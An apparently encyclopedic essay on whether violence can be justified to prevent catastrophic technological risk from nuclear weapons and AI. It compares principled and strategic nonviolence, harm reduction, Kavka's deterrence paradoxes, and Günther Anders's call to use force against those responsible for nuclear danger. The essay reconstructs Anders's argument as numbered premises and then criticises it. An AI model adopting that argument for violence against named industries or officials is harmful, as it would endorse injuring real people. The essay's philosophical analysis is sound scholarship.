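# Whether violence can be justified to prevent catastrophic technological risk, and how nonviolence and harm reduction compare

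## What counts as violence, nonviolence and harm reduction

Catastrophic technological risk is the chance that a technology will kill millions of people, or everyone. Nuclear weapons are the oldest example. Engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are newer, and experts disagree much more about how likely they are to cause such a catastrophe. People who want to prevent one mostly write, lobby, sue and march. Whether they, or a government acting on their warnings, could ever be right to use force is a question for moral philosophy. It is also partly a question about evidence, because the answer depends heavily on whether force would work.

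The debate usually starts when people who believe that a technology may kill everyone are asked why they only write and march. In AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it, the question is often a taunt. In its usual form, according to *Terrorism is bad actually*, critics say that people in AI safety would be attacking the industry if they meant what they said, and that their restraint shows they do not. The essay claims that almost no one says this in good faith. That may well be right, but the question still needs an answer, and opponents of abortion and of factory farming face it too. *Taking political violence seriously* accepts that violence by individuals is ineffective at best, and then considers the harder question of why so many worried people do not organise it on a larger scale. The question has become less hypothetical since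 April 2026, when attackers struck the homes of OpenAI's chief executive and of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, as Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reported.

### Three claims that seem to conflict

Behind the challenge lie three claims, and many people who fear a technological catastrophe accept all of them:

- Violence is wrong.
- The catastrophe is likely.
- People should do what prevents it.

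These claims conflict only if violence would prevent the catastrophe and nothing milder would, a premise that people who pose the challenge tend to leave unstated. The main positions in the debate differ over whether to reject that premise or qualify one of the claims.

Adherents of principled nonviolence refuse violence because they believe it is wrong whatever it might achieve. They qualify the duty to prevent the catastrophe, holding that people should use every permissible means but that violence is not permissible. Adherents of strategic nonviolence refuse violence because they expect other methods to work better. They can accept all three claims and reject the unstated premise, but their answer is then only as strong as their evidence that other methods work better.

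Several other positions qualify the claim that violence is wrong. Defenders of emergency self-defence make an exception for force against people who are responsible for an unjust threat. Defenders of a lesser-evil justification would sometimes also permit harm to people who have done nothing to lose their protection, if it prevents a much greater harm. Those who accept only lawful force, meaning force that public authorities use under rules people can learn and avoid breaking, keep the prohibition for private people but relax it for governments. Supporters of preventive strikes would also let a state use force against a threat that may arise later. Someone who simply weighs harms counts the wrongness of violence heavily but thinks a large enough benefit could outweigh it. Some supporters of sabotage do not dispute that violence is wrong but deny that breaking a machine is violence.

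A critic may argue that people who warn of catastrophe would be violent if they believed their own forecast, and that since they are not violent, they do not really believe it and perhaps nobody should. This argument fails because a person can believe the forecast without believing that violence would help. Greater confidence in the forecast does not repair the argument. Someone who is certain of doom must think that no act, violent or otherwise, will avert it. Someone who is nearly certain has to ask where the remaining hope comes from. If it comes from an agreement among governments, an attack that makes such an agreement harder to reach reduces what little hope there is. A person can also think catastrophe likely and still have enough doubt that irreversible harm to a particular human being looks reckless.

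### Which acts are violent

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pacifism*, people usually use "violence" to mean something like unjustified injury. Under that definition, it makes no sense to ask whether violence can be justified. Yet just war theorists, who hold that a war can be right if it meets certain moral conditions, speak of justified violence without contradicting themselves. A morally neutral definition of violence, as force that injures or kills people, leaves the question open.

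Three related kinds of act need separate terms. Property damage means breaking, disabling or destroying things. A threat is conduct meant to change what people do by making them expect injury or loss, even if nobody has touched them. State coercion is a government's use of penalties to make people comply, backed by physical force if they don't.

Activists disagree most about whether property damage counts as violence. An essay in the Sydney Review of Books compares two traditions of environmental protest. At the mass blockades of Ende Gelände, a German movement against coal, every participant pledged not to damage machines or infrastructure, which the climate writer Andreas Malm interprets as extending the ban on violence to property. In the 1980s, Earth First! and similar groups popularised tactics that were also called nonviolent direct action but sometimes included damaging mining or forestry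 equipment. Among opponents of advanced AI, the protest group Stop AI counts property damage as violence. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, rejects all illegal action, whether or not it is violent.

The main argument for the narrow definition is that people need a word for force against persons, and "violence" is the only one they have. A broken window and a broken arm are different sorts of loss, and someone who uses the same word for both will find it harder to explain why the arm matters more. Those who prefer the broad definition reply that many members of the public already use the word broadly, and that a movement they see as violent will suffer for it, however the movement defines the word. They add that property damage can escalate, since owners and police may use force to stop it, and that it can injure people whom nobody meant to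 hurt, since an arsonist cannot be sure that a building is empty. Even the broad definition has a lower limit, as few people would call graffiti violent.

These are good reasons for a movement to refuse property damage. They are weaker as reasons for calling it violence, because they concern its reputation and its risks, and a careless driver also puts bodies at risk without committing a violent act. The narrow sense, with property damage named separately, makes it possible to ask about each on its own. Hettinger, in *Lawbreaking and Ecoterrorism*, shows why that is worth doing. He imagines that radical environmental groups bring climate change and mass extinction to an end by a campaign aimed largely at machinery, ships and houses, with some public humiliation of people who eat meat. He then asks whether the campaign would count as terrorism, and separately whether it would be morally justified.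 A person could answer yes to both, or no to both, and the label would not have done the moral work in either case. (The arguments for permitting such damage are a matter for the discussion of civil disobedience.)

State coercion raises a different difficulty, because many people who say they oppose all violence also want police and armies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, opens *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* with a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that an unpaid tax leads to a fine, an unpaid fine to jail, and an attempt to escape jail to being shot. Yudkowsky at first drew the libertarian lesson that all government rests on violence, even where the violence is rightful. He still accepts that law and vigilantism both involve violence, but he now thinks it comes in "two different shapes". Readers who commented on the piece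 took the difference to be mainly one of predictability, and some doubted that it separates states from everyone else. One argued that in the English Civil War, Parliament's force against Charles I drew its legitimacy from norms that the Crown was violating. Another objected that lawful and unlawful force both work by fear of punishment.

A police officer who shoots and kills someone may be acting both legally and rightly. It still seems clearer to call the killing violence and then ask what justifies it than to give it a gentler name, which would hide what needs justifying.

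Some scholars use "violence" much more widely. Since the peace researcher Johan Galtung's work of 1969, they have spoken of "structural violence", meaning institutions and practices that stunt people's lives, such as racism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some researchers find the matching idea of "positive peace", a peace that includes justice and human flourishing, too broad and vague for empirical work. The wide usage is also a problem in the present debate, because if imposing a grave risk on the public is already violence, then a laboratory that builds a dangerous technology has used violence first, and almost any attack on it begins to look like defence. That conclusion might be true, but it needs an argument about risk and responsibility, not just a definition.

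### Kinds of nonviolence

People refuse violence for quite different reasons. PhilPapers' *Peace and Nonviolence*, a guide to the philosophical literature, notes that the historical justifications were religious or moral, and that writers have more recently appealed to psychological well-being or strategic effectiveness. Two people on the same march may behave identically even though one rejects violence on principle and the other for strategic reasons. The difference becomes clear when someone asks whether they would use violence if it were sure to work.

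In *On Pacifism* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Victor Tadros, a legal philosopher at the University of Warwick, considers a case in which you can save millions of people only by harming the person who will otherwise kill them. He thinks that you may harm that person, and perhaps must, and concludes that principled pacifism is "clearly false". A convinced pacifist will reject his verdict on the case, so it is more useful for identifying who holds the principle without exception than for refuting it. The case also assumes you know who the killer is and that harming him will succeed, which people rarely know in real life.

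Contingent pacifism lies between the two commitments. Tadros defines it as the view that violence is always wrong in the real world, though it would be right in some hypothetical cases. A contingent pacifist must believe both that violence would not solve current problems and that the permissible cases will not arise in the foreseeable future. Tadros doubts that anyone can be confident of the latter, and one of his examples is a terrorist organisation on its way to acquiring a nuclear weapon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term more loosely, for any pacifism that allows exceptions. That usage includes Bertrand Russell, who considered himself a pacifist, supported the war against Nazi Germany, and held that very few wars are worth fighting. It also includes David Cortright, whose pacifism is absolute about nuclear war and conditional about other kinds of conflict.

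Pacificism, with the extra syllable, is different from pacifism. The American philosopher William James used "pacific-ism" in 1910 to describe his rejection of militarism. The historian Martin Ceadel later defined the word more precisely as the view that violence should be prevented and eventually abolished, but that controlled force is sometimes needed on the way. Ceadel placed it fourth among five attitudes to war. Militarists glorify fighting. Crusaders accept aggressive war where it promotes justice. Defencists accept war only in self-defence and think that strong defences keep the peace. Pacificists want to end war by political reform, and pacifists refuse to take part in it at all. According to *Christian Pacifism in the Era of Two World Wars*, many peace campaigners have been pacificists because they put their hopes in international institutions, socialism or the abolition of nuclear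 weapons rather than in a personal renunciation of war, and would have accepted military force if it were essential to achieve or protect those reforms.

The distinction between pacifists and pacificists is useful here, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it has not won wide acceptance, and in everyday English "pacifist" now covers both groups. A campaigner who marches peacefully for a treaty against a dangerous technology, and who expects governments to enforce the treaty against a state that breaks it, is a pacificist, so critics are wrong to accuse her of betraying her pacifism.

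### Harm reduction

The term "harm reduction" comes from drug policy, where it became common in the 1980s. Needle exchange is the clearest example. People who share needles to inject drugs pass on HIV and hepatitis. A needle exchange gives them sterile needles, takes back the used ones, and does not require them to stop injecting. The staff may well wish they would stop, but judge that they will inject today anyway and that infection is a harm the service can prevent. Opponents object that the service condones drug use and may encourage it. Supporters answer that whether it encourages drug use can be measured, and that abstinence programmes leave people to fall ill in the meantime.

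In arguments about catastrophic risk, the same idea can also justify a smaller harm to avert a larger one. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* argues this way, though without using the term. Members of the group planned to block the company's entrances, stand trial, and plead necessity, a legal defence for someone who breaks the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. They intended to testify about imminent harms as well as extinction, and they acknowledged that climate activists had tried the same defence with mixed results. The harm they planned was small, since a blocked door delays and inconveniences people. But the argument doesn't limit how much harm is acceptable, and when the harm to be averted is human extinction, it could justify nearly anything.

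Needle exchange gives less support to the idea that violence can be harm reduction than the shared name suggests. The exchange injures nobody. The harm it tolerates would have happened anyway and falls on its users, who can walk away. A person who uses force to slow a technology creates a new harm and imposes it on somebody who has not agreed to bear it. Such force has to be defended as a lesser evil, while needle exchange does not.

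Harm reduction can also mean keeping a conflict at its least harmful level. This sense is closer to needle exchange, because the confrontation is going to happen and the people in it try to reduce the harm it does. For example, blockaders promise to leave the machines alone, police arrest protesters without beating them, and organisers give angry members something lawful to do. Tadros describes a related restraint on force, which he calls necessitism. A necessitist accepts violence only where no alternative would secure the same end, and works hard to find such an alternative. People who reject force also use the language of lesser evils. Tadros notes that Martin Luther King Jr. saw his pacifism "not as sinless but as the lesser evil in the circumstances".

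These two uses can lead a campaigner to opposite conclusions. Suppose she is considering sabotage. If she only compares the damage with the catastrophe, the damage looks trivial. If she also considers how the other side will respond, and how her own side will respond in turn, the same act may look like the start of something much worse. An honest count of the harm has to include both the damage and the responses that follow.

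### From persuasion to lethal force

The table lists the available methods roughly in order of how much injury they cause. It has separate columns for private people and states because the legality, scale and accountability of the same step can depend on who takes it.

| Kind of method | Private people | States |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Writing, petitions, lobbying | Diplomacy, public warnings |
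| Pressure without lawbreaking | Boycotts, strikes, resignations, lawsuits, lawful marches | Taxes, licences, export controls, treaties with inspections |
| Disruption and penalties | Sit-ins, trespass, blockades | Fines, sanctions, closure of facilities |
| Property damage | Sabotage | Destruction of banned equipment, sabotage abroad |
| Threats of injury | Intimidation | Ultimatums, military deterrence |
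| Force short of killing | Assault | Arrest, imprisonment |
| Lethal force | Killing | Police shootings, military strikes, war |

The order is approximate. Ten years in prison is a greater harm than a punch, though both count as force short of killing. A hunger strike does not fit naturally in the table because the striker harms herself. Threats are also harder to treat as a separate category for states than for private people because, as O'Rourke's chain suggests, a fine already implies possible force against anyone who keeps refusing to pay. Some acts belong in two rows. A government that bombs a building at night, hoping it is empty, is targeting property while accepting that it may kill someone.

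## Whether a commitment to nonviolence can allow for force later

Most people who refuse violence today have never said whether they would refuse it in every future. Some of them expect that a government may eventually have to use force against a dangerous technology, and a few suspect that somebody else will have to if governments don't. Whether these views are consistent with a commitment to nonviolence depends on what the commitment is and why they hold it.

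### The case for refusing violence

Leo Tolstoy, the Russian novelist who became a Christian anarchist, held the strictest view. He took literally Jesus's instruction in the Sermon on the Mount not to resist one who is evil. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that people can escape violence only through "the submissive and peaceful endurance of it". A rule with no exceptions has one practical merit, that nobody can argue himself into making an exception, but it offers little to a person whose main concern is to stop the evil.

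Tolstoy inspired Mohandas Gandhi, and Gandhi's campaigns in India inspired Martin Luther King Jr., but King insisted that he did not preach non-resistance. In *Address at the Thirty-sixth Annual Dinner of the War Resisters League*, King (1959) told an American pacifist organisation that there was "a world of difference" between it and nonviolent resistance. The nonviolent resister refuses to cooperate with an injustice, goes to jail if necessary, and accepts blows without returning them. King hoped that this suffering would shame the opponent and win the respect of people who had not taken sides, but he did not expect it to work quickly. In *Pilgrimage to nonviolence*, King (1960) wrote that privileged people at first respond bitterly even to nonviolent demands, and that the method changes those who practise it before it reaches the opponent's conscience. That is a slow process to rely on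 if a catastrophe may be only a few years away.

Gandhi's case depends on a claim about means and ends. In July 1946 he wrote in his weekly newspaper *Harijan*, in a passage reprinted in *Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear War*, that "only evil can come out of evil, as good out of good". He did not quite mean this as a law of history, which would be false, because he had just granted that good often does come out of evil, though he called that God's plan, not man's. It is more defensible to read him as meaning that nobody who does evil can count on good coming of it. Read this way, his claim is about the limits of human foresight, and people who don't share his religion might accept it too.

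When correspondents asked Gandhi whether Hiroshima had destroyed his faith in nonviolence, he answered that his faith had grown stronger. He recalled telling himself, when he heard the news, that unless the world now adopted nonviolence the result would be "certain suicide for mankind". American friends suggested that the bomb might disgust the world into peace. Gandhi compared this to a man who eats sweets until he feels sick, then returns to them with more appetite once the nausea has passed. Someone else suggested that nations armed with the bomb would not dare to use it, an idea strategists would later call deterrence. Gandhi disagreed, saying that the prospect of greater destruction would excite a violent man, and concluded that a counter-bomb could not destroy the bomb.

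Gandhi's prediction about deterrence looks wrong so far, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but eighty years is not long for a danger that has no end date. His claim that the bomb is powerless against the force of the spirit is harder to assess. A nuclear explosion kills nonviolent people as easily as anyone else. Gandhi presumably meant that it could not make them hate or submit, but that does little to answer the fear that nobody will survive.

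King reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. As a student he thought that war, though never good in itself, could be a "negative good" when it stopped the spread of an evil force, and that it might be preferable to surrendering to a totalitarian system. By 1960 he had decided that war with modern weapons could no longer be a negative good. He wrote that the choice was no longer between violence and nonviolence but "either nonviolence or nonexistence." He had used nearly the same words to the War Resisters League a year earlier. The quotation collection WIST (2016) records that he repeated them at the National Cathedral in Washington on 31 March 1968, four days before his murder. According to the Arms Control Association's *Martin Luther King on Non-Violence and Disarmament*, he had called for a ban on both the development and the use of nuclear weapons in December 1957.

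For both men, nuclear weapons were a reason to adopt nonviolence. King argued that a war can be excused only if it prevents something worse, so a nuclear war, which could destroy everything, can never be excused. This is a strong argument against wars between nuclear powers and against anything likely to start one. It does not apply to a police raid or to a war with no risk of nuclear use, but King had other reasons, religious and practical, for refusing violence inside a country.

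The argument also fits nuclear weapons better than it fits some newer dangers. If every state gave up violence, nuclear war could happen only by accident. But an engineered pathogen could escape from a laboratory whose staff mean no harm, and people who fear advanced AI mostly fear that its builders will lose control of it. Universal nonviolence would not remove those dangers, but it might make them easier to manage, because states that don't fear attack have less reason to race one another.

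Jonathan Schell, an American writer on nuclear weapons, made a historical case for King's slogan in *The Unconquerable World* (2003). He thought that violence had stopped working as a political tool and that nonviolent action could replace it at every level of politics. In his view, nuclear weapons had made war between great powers unusable as a last resort, and guerrilla wars had shown that a superior army could win battles and still fail to rule a united population. Schell concluded that power depends on consent, which people can withdraw, and he took the largely peaceful collapse of Soviet rule in eastern Europe as evidence that withdrawing it can be very effective.

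Schell's argument is about ruling people, and someone who wants to stop a technology may reply that he only wants a particular machine to stop. But a technology that many people know how to build will stay stopped only while most of them agree not to build it, so he too would eventually need their consent.

### Objections to pacifism

The British Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe fiercely criticized the bombing of Hiroshima, but she thought pacifism was both false and harmful. In *War and Murder*, Anscombe (1961) argued that people need society, that society generally needs coercive authority, and that the authority that puts down violent criminals must sometimes also fight enemies abroad. She concluded that force is not evil in itself, but killing the innocent is. By "the innocent" she meant people who are not themselves engaged in an unjust attack or a similar wrong.

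Anscombe's more original complaint is that pacifists teach people to see no difference between shedding innocent blood and shedding any blood. She thought most of those people would not become pacifists. They would come to believe that all fighting is wicked, find that they could not avoid fighting, and so "set no limits to it". She compared them to merchants in a society that came to think honesty required owning no property. The merchants would respect the ideal, regard themselves as already compromised, and swindle as much as they found convenient. Feser (2025) restates the argument, claiming that pacifism inadvertently helps those who rationalise the murder of innocents.

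Pacifists can reply that a doctrine may be true even if people who reject it misuse it. The support for the historical claim is also weak. Anscombe said that pacifism had "a great share" in making people forget the law against killing the innocent, but she attributed the Allied destruction of cities largely to hatred and the demand for unconditional surrender. Even so, her warning gives another reason to define violence narrowly. If a movement calls property damage and murder equally violent, it gives members who abandon nonviolence no reason to stop at property damage.

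Victor Tadros, writing on the Blog of the APA, rejects pacifism as Anscombe does, but he makes nearly the opposite guess about how preaching it affects the public. He thinks Gandhi and King would probably have achieved less with the message that violence is rarely the answer, because it is hard to inspire people with a qualified slogan. Where people are too ready to fight, he suggests, preaching an overstated doctrine may be the best option. Neither he nor Anscombe offers much evidence, and the effect could well differ from one public to another.

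Anscombe's own position is open to an objection about foreseen deaths. Deng (2025), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Just War, Legitimate Killing, and Double Effect*, takes her central thesis to be that nothing can justify the deliberate killing of innocents in war. This does not rule out every act that kills innocents, because Anscombe accepted the principle of double effect, which distinguishes the harm a person intends from the harm she only foresees. Dumitrescu (2019), in *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions*, objects that this seems to let a commander bomb a munitions factory knowing that civilians will die. Many pacifists similarly argue that people who plan modern wars know that many innocent people will be killed, and that it makes no difference to the victims whether their deaths are intended or a side effect.

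Jan Narveson, a Canadian philosopher, argued in 1965 that pacifism contradicts itself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the objection, pacifists refuse violence because they respect people's lives and rights, yet they will not take the steps needed to defend those lives from an aggressor. Narveson's critics reply that this is no more contradictory than killing to protect life. The reply seems right as far as logic goes. Someone who thinks it wrong to lie does not contradict herself by refusing to tell one lie that would prevent five others, because she treats honesty as a limit on what she may do, not as something to maximise. A pacifist can treat life the same way.

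This answer removes the contradiction but doesn't address what happens to the victims. A pacifist may give up her own right to defence, but she can't give up someone else's. Critics therefore accuse pacifists of protecting their own moral purity while others die. Some absolutists accept the charge and reply that people should keep themselves as morally pure as they can, and that the world would be better if everyone did. No doubt it would, but the charge concerns situations in which someone has already chosen violence.

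King responded more candidly, telling the War Resisters League that advocates of nonviolence would have greater appeal if they did not claim to be free of the moral dilemmas that trouble everyone else. He also reminded them that Gandhi considered violence better than cowardice, but believed that nonviolent resistance was always available as a third choice. It probably is always available, but it may not always succeed in time, and the clean-hands objection is about that possibility.

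### Four ways to expect force and remain nonviolent

The simplest way to leave room for force is to say that nonviolence applies to private people but not to governments. Anscombe's view was close to this. She thought that normally only rulers and those under their command may set out to kill, and that a private person who is attacked may use force that kills the attacker but must not aim at his death. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction. Some religious traditions have a narrower version, in which clergy renounce violence but ordinary believers need not.

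Gandhi once came close to this position. In September 1947, soon after the partition of India, he said that the Indian government would have to go to war if Pakistan persistently refused to correct a proved wrong and there was no other way to secure justice. According to *Gandhi on War*, in Papers Past, he added, "As for myself, my way is different," and said that he could never be a party to an army, navy or air force. He was describing what such a government would do more than endorsing it, but he clearly thought that a person could foresee a war, and even say what would make it necessary, while refusing to take part.

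Someone who limits nonviolence to private people no longer claims that violence is wrong in itself, only that some people may not use it. She also has to accept responsibility for what she asks of the state, since a pacificist who demands an enforceable treaty is asking others to use force, if necessary, that she would not use herself. The position is of little help when the government itself is building the dangerous technology. Anyone who adopts Anscombe's division of labour between the state and private people will have to address the question of rightful rebellion, which she set aside.

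A second possibility is to hold to nonviolence until force is the last resort. But this is roughly what just war theorists and Tadros's necessitists already believe. Someone who refuses violence only while something else might work has no distinctively nonviolent commitment beyond patience. Gandhi harshly criticized a version of this position, because he saw a refusal to kill that depends on results as only an early stage of violence. In the Satyagraha Foundation's *Non-violence and the Indian Crisis*, he discusses activists who would not kill but would destroy property, and predicts that they will "immediately revert to killing" when their slow methods fail.

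It is also hard to know when the last resort has arrived. Sceptical pacifists point out that trying a nonviolent method once is not enough, since a campaign that fails this year may succeed in five. With a catastrophic technology there may not be five years, and nobody knows how much time there is. Someone who waits for certainty may wait until after the disaster, but someone who acts early enough to be sure of preventing it will probably act while other methods could still have worked. Even the failure of every peaceful method would not show that violence would succeed, although people who have run out of options easily assume that it does.

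Another approach is to treat nonviolence as a binding rule, even though it may give the wrong answer in rare cases, on the grounds that people who judge case by case will make more serious mistakes than people who follow the rule. King gave a religious reason for distrusting such judgments in 1960, when he wrote that human sinfulness leads us to "use our minds to rationalize our actions". Anscombe disagreed with him on most of this subject, but she also thought that individuals and nations constantly and wrongly believe themselves to be in the right.

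Suppose that in a hundred separate situations someone becomes convinced that only violence can prevent a catastrophe, and that one of the hundred is right. If each of the other ninety-nine would kill one person for nothing, the rule saves ninety-nine lives but allows a catastrophe that may kill millions. On those made-up figures, the rule does more harm than good. It is easier to defend if mistaken attacks also make a catastrophe more likely, perhaps by discrediting those who warn of it or by ruining the chance of a treaty. If each mistaken attack raises the probability of catastrophe by a little more than one percentage point, the rule does more good than harm, even if the one justified attack would have turned certain disaster into certain safety. A defender of the rule therefore has to rely much more on how attacks affect the larger danger than on how many people they kill directly.

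A defender of a rule against violence also has to decide whether to include an exception for enormous stakes. Gregory Kavka, an American philosopher, raised this problem for rule-utilitarians, who judge acts by rules and rules by their results. If they include the exception, people must again rely on the judgement that the rule was supposed to replace, in exactly the cases where they are most frightened. Without the exception, a theory based on consequences ignores the largest ones. A person who accepts the rule without the exception has to admit that she might one day refuse to act when acting would have been right. She has to believe that it is worth giving up her own best judgement when it matters most.

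Finally, a person can refuse force absolutely and accept the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Michael Allen Fox considers even military action to protect people from severe human-rights violations unjustified, and that he admits this conclusion is uncomfortable. An absolutist of this kind can consistently expect that force may be needed to prevent the catastrophe and still hold that it is not permitted, since she may think that some disasters can be prevented only by doing wrong.

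Absolute nonviolence could allow great suffering, and not only for the person who holds to it. A believer who trusts in divine justice can hope that God will redeem that suffering. A secular absolutist has no such hope, and in the case of extinction she would be accepting the deaths of billions of people who never agreed to her principle. Some will find this noble and others monstrous, but it is at least clear what she would be giving up.

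### Whether the intention to use force is already wrong

Suppose someone is peaceful now but intends to use force if a certain line is crossed. If the force would be wrong, is the intention already wrong? In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) began from a principle that nearly everyone accepts, which he called the Wrongful Intentions Principle. It holds that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems to apply to conditional intentions as well. If I resolve to kill my neighbour the next time he insults me, my resolution is wrong even if he never insults me again.

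Kavka then described a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its enemy would discover a bluff. The retaliation itself would be wrong, since it would kill many millions of innocent people and perhaps everyone. He named such cases Special Deterrent Situations and gave them four conditions:

- To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, the defender probably has to intend, conditionally, to harm innocent people.
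- The intention would very probably deter the offence.
- The harms of the offence and of the retaliation are both very large and roughly equal, or the retaliation would do less harm.
- If the offence happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

In such a situation, Kavka argued, it can be right to form the intention although it would be wrong to carry it out. Most intentions matter because they lead to acts, but a deterrent intention itself affects the opponent, and if it succeeds, nobody performs the act. His argument also assumes that people should do what is most useful when very great harm and serious injustice are at stake. He limited this assumption to cases with at most a small risk of committing an inherently evil act, and hoped that even someone who absolutely forbids such acts could then accept it.

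This leads to a second paradox, that a rational and good person could not sincerely intend to retaliate, because she would see that she must not. To acquire the intention, she would have to make herself worse, for example by putting herself through a process that changed her values. Kavka distinguished deliberately risking killing, as when someone drives dangerously to get a patient to hospital, from risking *deliberately killing*, as when a mild young man joins a violent gang that may turn him into someone who kills deliberately. Kavka found it hard to accept that morality could ever require a person to corrupt herself in this way, and he ended without a solution.

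Other philosophers have accepted parts of the argument. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, rejects the claim that nuclear deterrence is wrong because of the conditional intention it involves, although he thinks there are other strong moral arguments against it. David Lewis sided with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains*, but cautioned that not every case of deterrence produces the paradox. Kavka himself had said that real examples would be few, since a defender usually has some hope of deterring an attack by bluffing.

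Very little of this helps a campaigner who plans to turn violent later. If her plan is private, it deters nobody, and Kavka's exception does not apply. Her intention is then as good or as bad as the act she intends. If the act would be permissible when the time came, she does nothing wrong by intending it, though it is hard to call her a principled opponent of violence. If the act would be wrong, she is already wrong to intend it, like the man with the rude neighbour. A public threat might in theory deter someone, but Kavka's conditions are demanding, and a small group that threatens a company or a government seems more likely to draw a police response than to stop a research programme.

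Expecting force is different from intending it. A person who believes that a government will probably have to enforce a ban is making a forecast, and the Wrongful Intentions Principle does not apply to forecasts. She comes closer to intending force when she starts to prepare for it. A group that trains its members to be ready for violence, while hoping never to need it, takes the same risk as Kavka's young man.

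### The danger of a stated threshold

A threshold such as "nonviolence until all hope of regulation is gone" has a weakness, because the person it restrains also decides when it has been crossed. She will have to decide while frightened, tired and surrounded by people who agree with her. If a whole group adopts the threshold, in practice it is crossed when the least patient member thinks so. People do abandon nonviolence under this kind of strain, as Stop AI saw when Sam Kirchner broke with nonviolence. Even Gandhi, in a February 1946 text held by the BJP Library, would not guarantee that he would hold the same beliefs the next day.

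Refusing to state a threshold is not clearly better. Many people who call a moral rule absolute would make an exception for a catastrophe, and Kavka cites several eminent philosophers who acknowledge that such exceptions might be necessary. Someone who keeps her threshold to herself still has one, and nobody can argue with her about it. Crossing a threshold is also not always a mistake. Albert Einstein belonged to the War Resisters League in the early 1930s and gave up strict pacifism after Hitler came to power. The American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison compromised his pacifism to support the Union in the Civil War, to help free the slaves. Few people now think that either man should have kept to strict pacifism.

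Both of them, however, supported a government's war, and neither concluded that he personally should kill a slaveholder or a Nazi. This suggests a less dangerous way to state a threshold for using force. Someone who says "I will fight when I judge that hope is gone" relies only on her own judgment. If she says instead "I would support my government in enforcing this treaty if inspectors found a serious breach," her threshold depends on events that other people can check and on a decision that is not hers alone, so she cannot meet it just by becoming more frightened. It can still go wrong, because governments deceive themselves and their citizens about the need for war.

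## The case for force as emergency self-defence

After decades in the peace movement, Günther Anders declared at eighty-four that nonviolence had failed. Born in Breslau in 1902, he studied under Martin Heidegger, was Hannah Arendt's first husband, and fled from the Nazis to France and later to the United States. In 1950 he moved to Vienna, where he wrote extensively about the atomic bomb. Bousquet's *Nuclear existentialism* groups him with Karl Jaspers and Hans Morgenthau, who also tried to work out what it means that the human species can now die. One of Anders's central ideas was the "Promethean gap", by which he meant that people can make far more than they can imagine, understand or answer for.

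Anders's change of mind became public after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986. That December he told Manfred Bissinger, the editor of the West German magazine *Natur*, that nonviolence could no longer achieve anything. The interview was reprinted in the book *Gewalt* (1987), whose full title translates as "Violence: yes or no", together with replies from public figures and some sharper texts by Anders. In *State of Emergency and Self-Defense*, Anders (1986) made his case more fully, as an interview with an imaginary, easily shocked questioner. The English text was translated from a Spanish translation, and in places it differs from the German that Mosshammer (2012) quotes in *Der Begriff der Geschichte bei Günther Anders*.

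Anders thought that states had no alternative to peace, because a war between nuclear powers would destroy whatever it was meant to win, but that private people who lived under the nuclear threat had a right to fight those who imposed it on them. Most people who are not pacifists hold nearly the opposite view. They think private people should use force only when they are under attack, and otherwise leave it to governments.

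### Anders's argument

Anders was a polemicist and did not set out his premises in order. A fair reconstruction has six of them and a conclusion:

1. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power threaten to kill everyone alive and to prevent anyone from living later.
2. The people in power who build or promote them, or who knowingly accept the risk, are threatening everyone else, even if they wish nobody harm.
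3. Anyone threatened with death has a natural right of self-defence, which does not depend on permission from a state.
4. The danger is global and constant, so everyone has this right now and may use it on behalf of future generations.
5. Nonviolent methods cannot remove the danger.
6. Violence against the people responsible can remove it, or at least reduce it.
7. Therefore the threatened may use violence against those people, and have a duty to do so, until the danger is gone.

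The second premise is more original than it looks. Anders said, in a passage Bayer (2012) translates in *El fin del pacifismo*, that the world was in danger less from people who want to kill than from people who know the risks and still think only in technical and commercial terms. The German word *Gewalt* can mean both power and violence, which made it easier for him to describe a lawful industry as violent. *Entre légitime défense et état d'urgence* usefully calls this kind of threat "passive legal violence". The idea resembles the broad concept of structural violence and has the same drawback, that it can settle by definition who attacked first.

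Anders supported the third premise by appealing to natural law, international law and even church law, and claimed that since Kant nobody had needed to justify the rule that "morality is above the law". Citing Kant is awkward here, because he denied that subjects have a right to rebel. But the premise is widely accepted. For example, a person under attack does not need official permission to fight back.

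In German criminal law, *Notwehr* is self-defence against a present and unlawful attack. *Notstand*, which is closer to what English-speaking lawyers call necessity, allows a person to break a law to avert a present danger if nothing else will avert it and the interest she protects substantially outweighs the one she harms. Anders moved from the existence of a *Notstand* to a right of *Notwehr*, which doesn't follow, because a danger such as a flood need not be an attack. The operators of a licensed reactor are not attacking anyone in the legal sense. The distinction is also a moral one, so it matters even if, as Anders would have answered, he was not arguing about law. A person who acts from necessity may harm people who, unlike an attacker, have not lost their protection against being harmed.

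The translation is misleading in two other places. In English, Anders would use violence only "as a last resort". The German word is *Verzweiflungsmittel*, a means of desperation. "Last resort" implies that people have already tried or ruled out the alternatives, whereas desperation is a state of mind. In the English version, he also declares that those who accept mass annihilation "do not have the right to continue to exist". The German is nearer to "there must be no more of them" and doesn't mention rights, so the line is weak evidence that he had a theory of how people lose their rights.

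The translators did not invent Anders's extremism. In the magazine interview he spoke of threatening politicians and making them "ineffective", and hoped the threat alone would frighten them. In the book's later texts he called on people to break the taboo against killing, and he wrote this call as a commandment. Mosshammer, who is sympathetic to Anders, thinks his demand that such people disappear sounds almost totalitarian.

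### Why he thought protest inadequate

Anders complained that peaceful protesters only pretended to act. He compared their demonstrations to the "happenings" of the 1960s, playful events that artists staged for audiences of friends. A fast, he argued, hurts only the person who fasts, and police in riot gear cannot even take the flowers that protesters hold out to them. He especially scorned the guitars and hot dogs. He thought it shameful to make a declaration that has no effect, because it lets people feel they have resisted when they have only performed.

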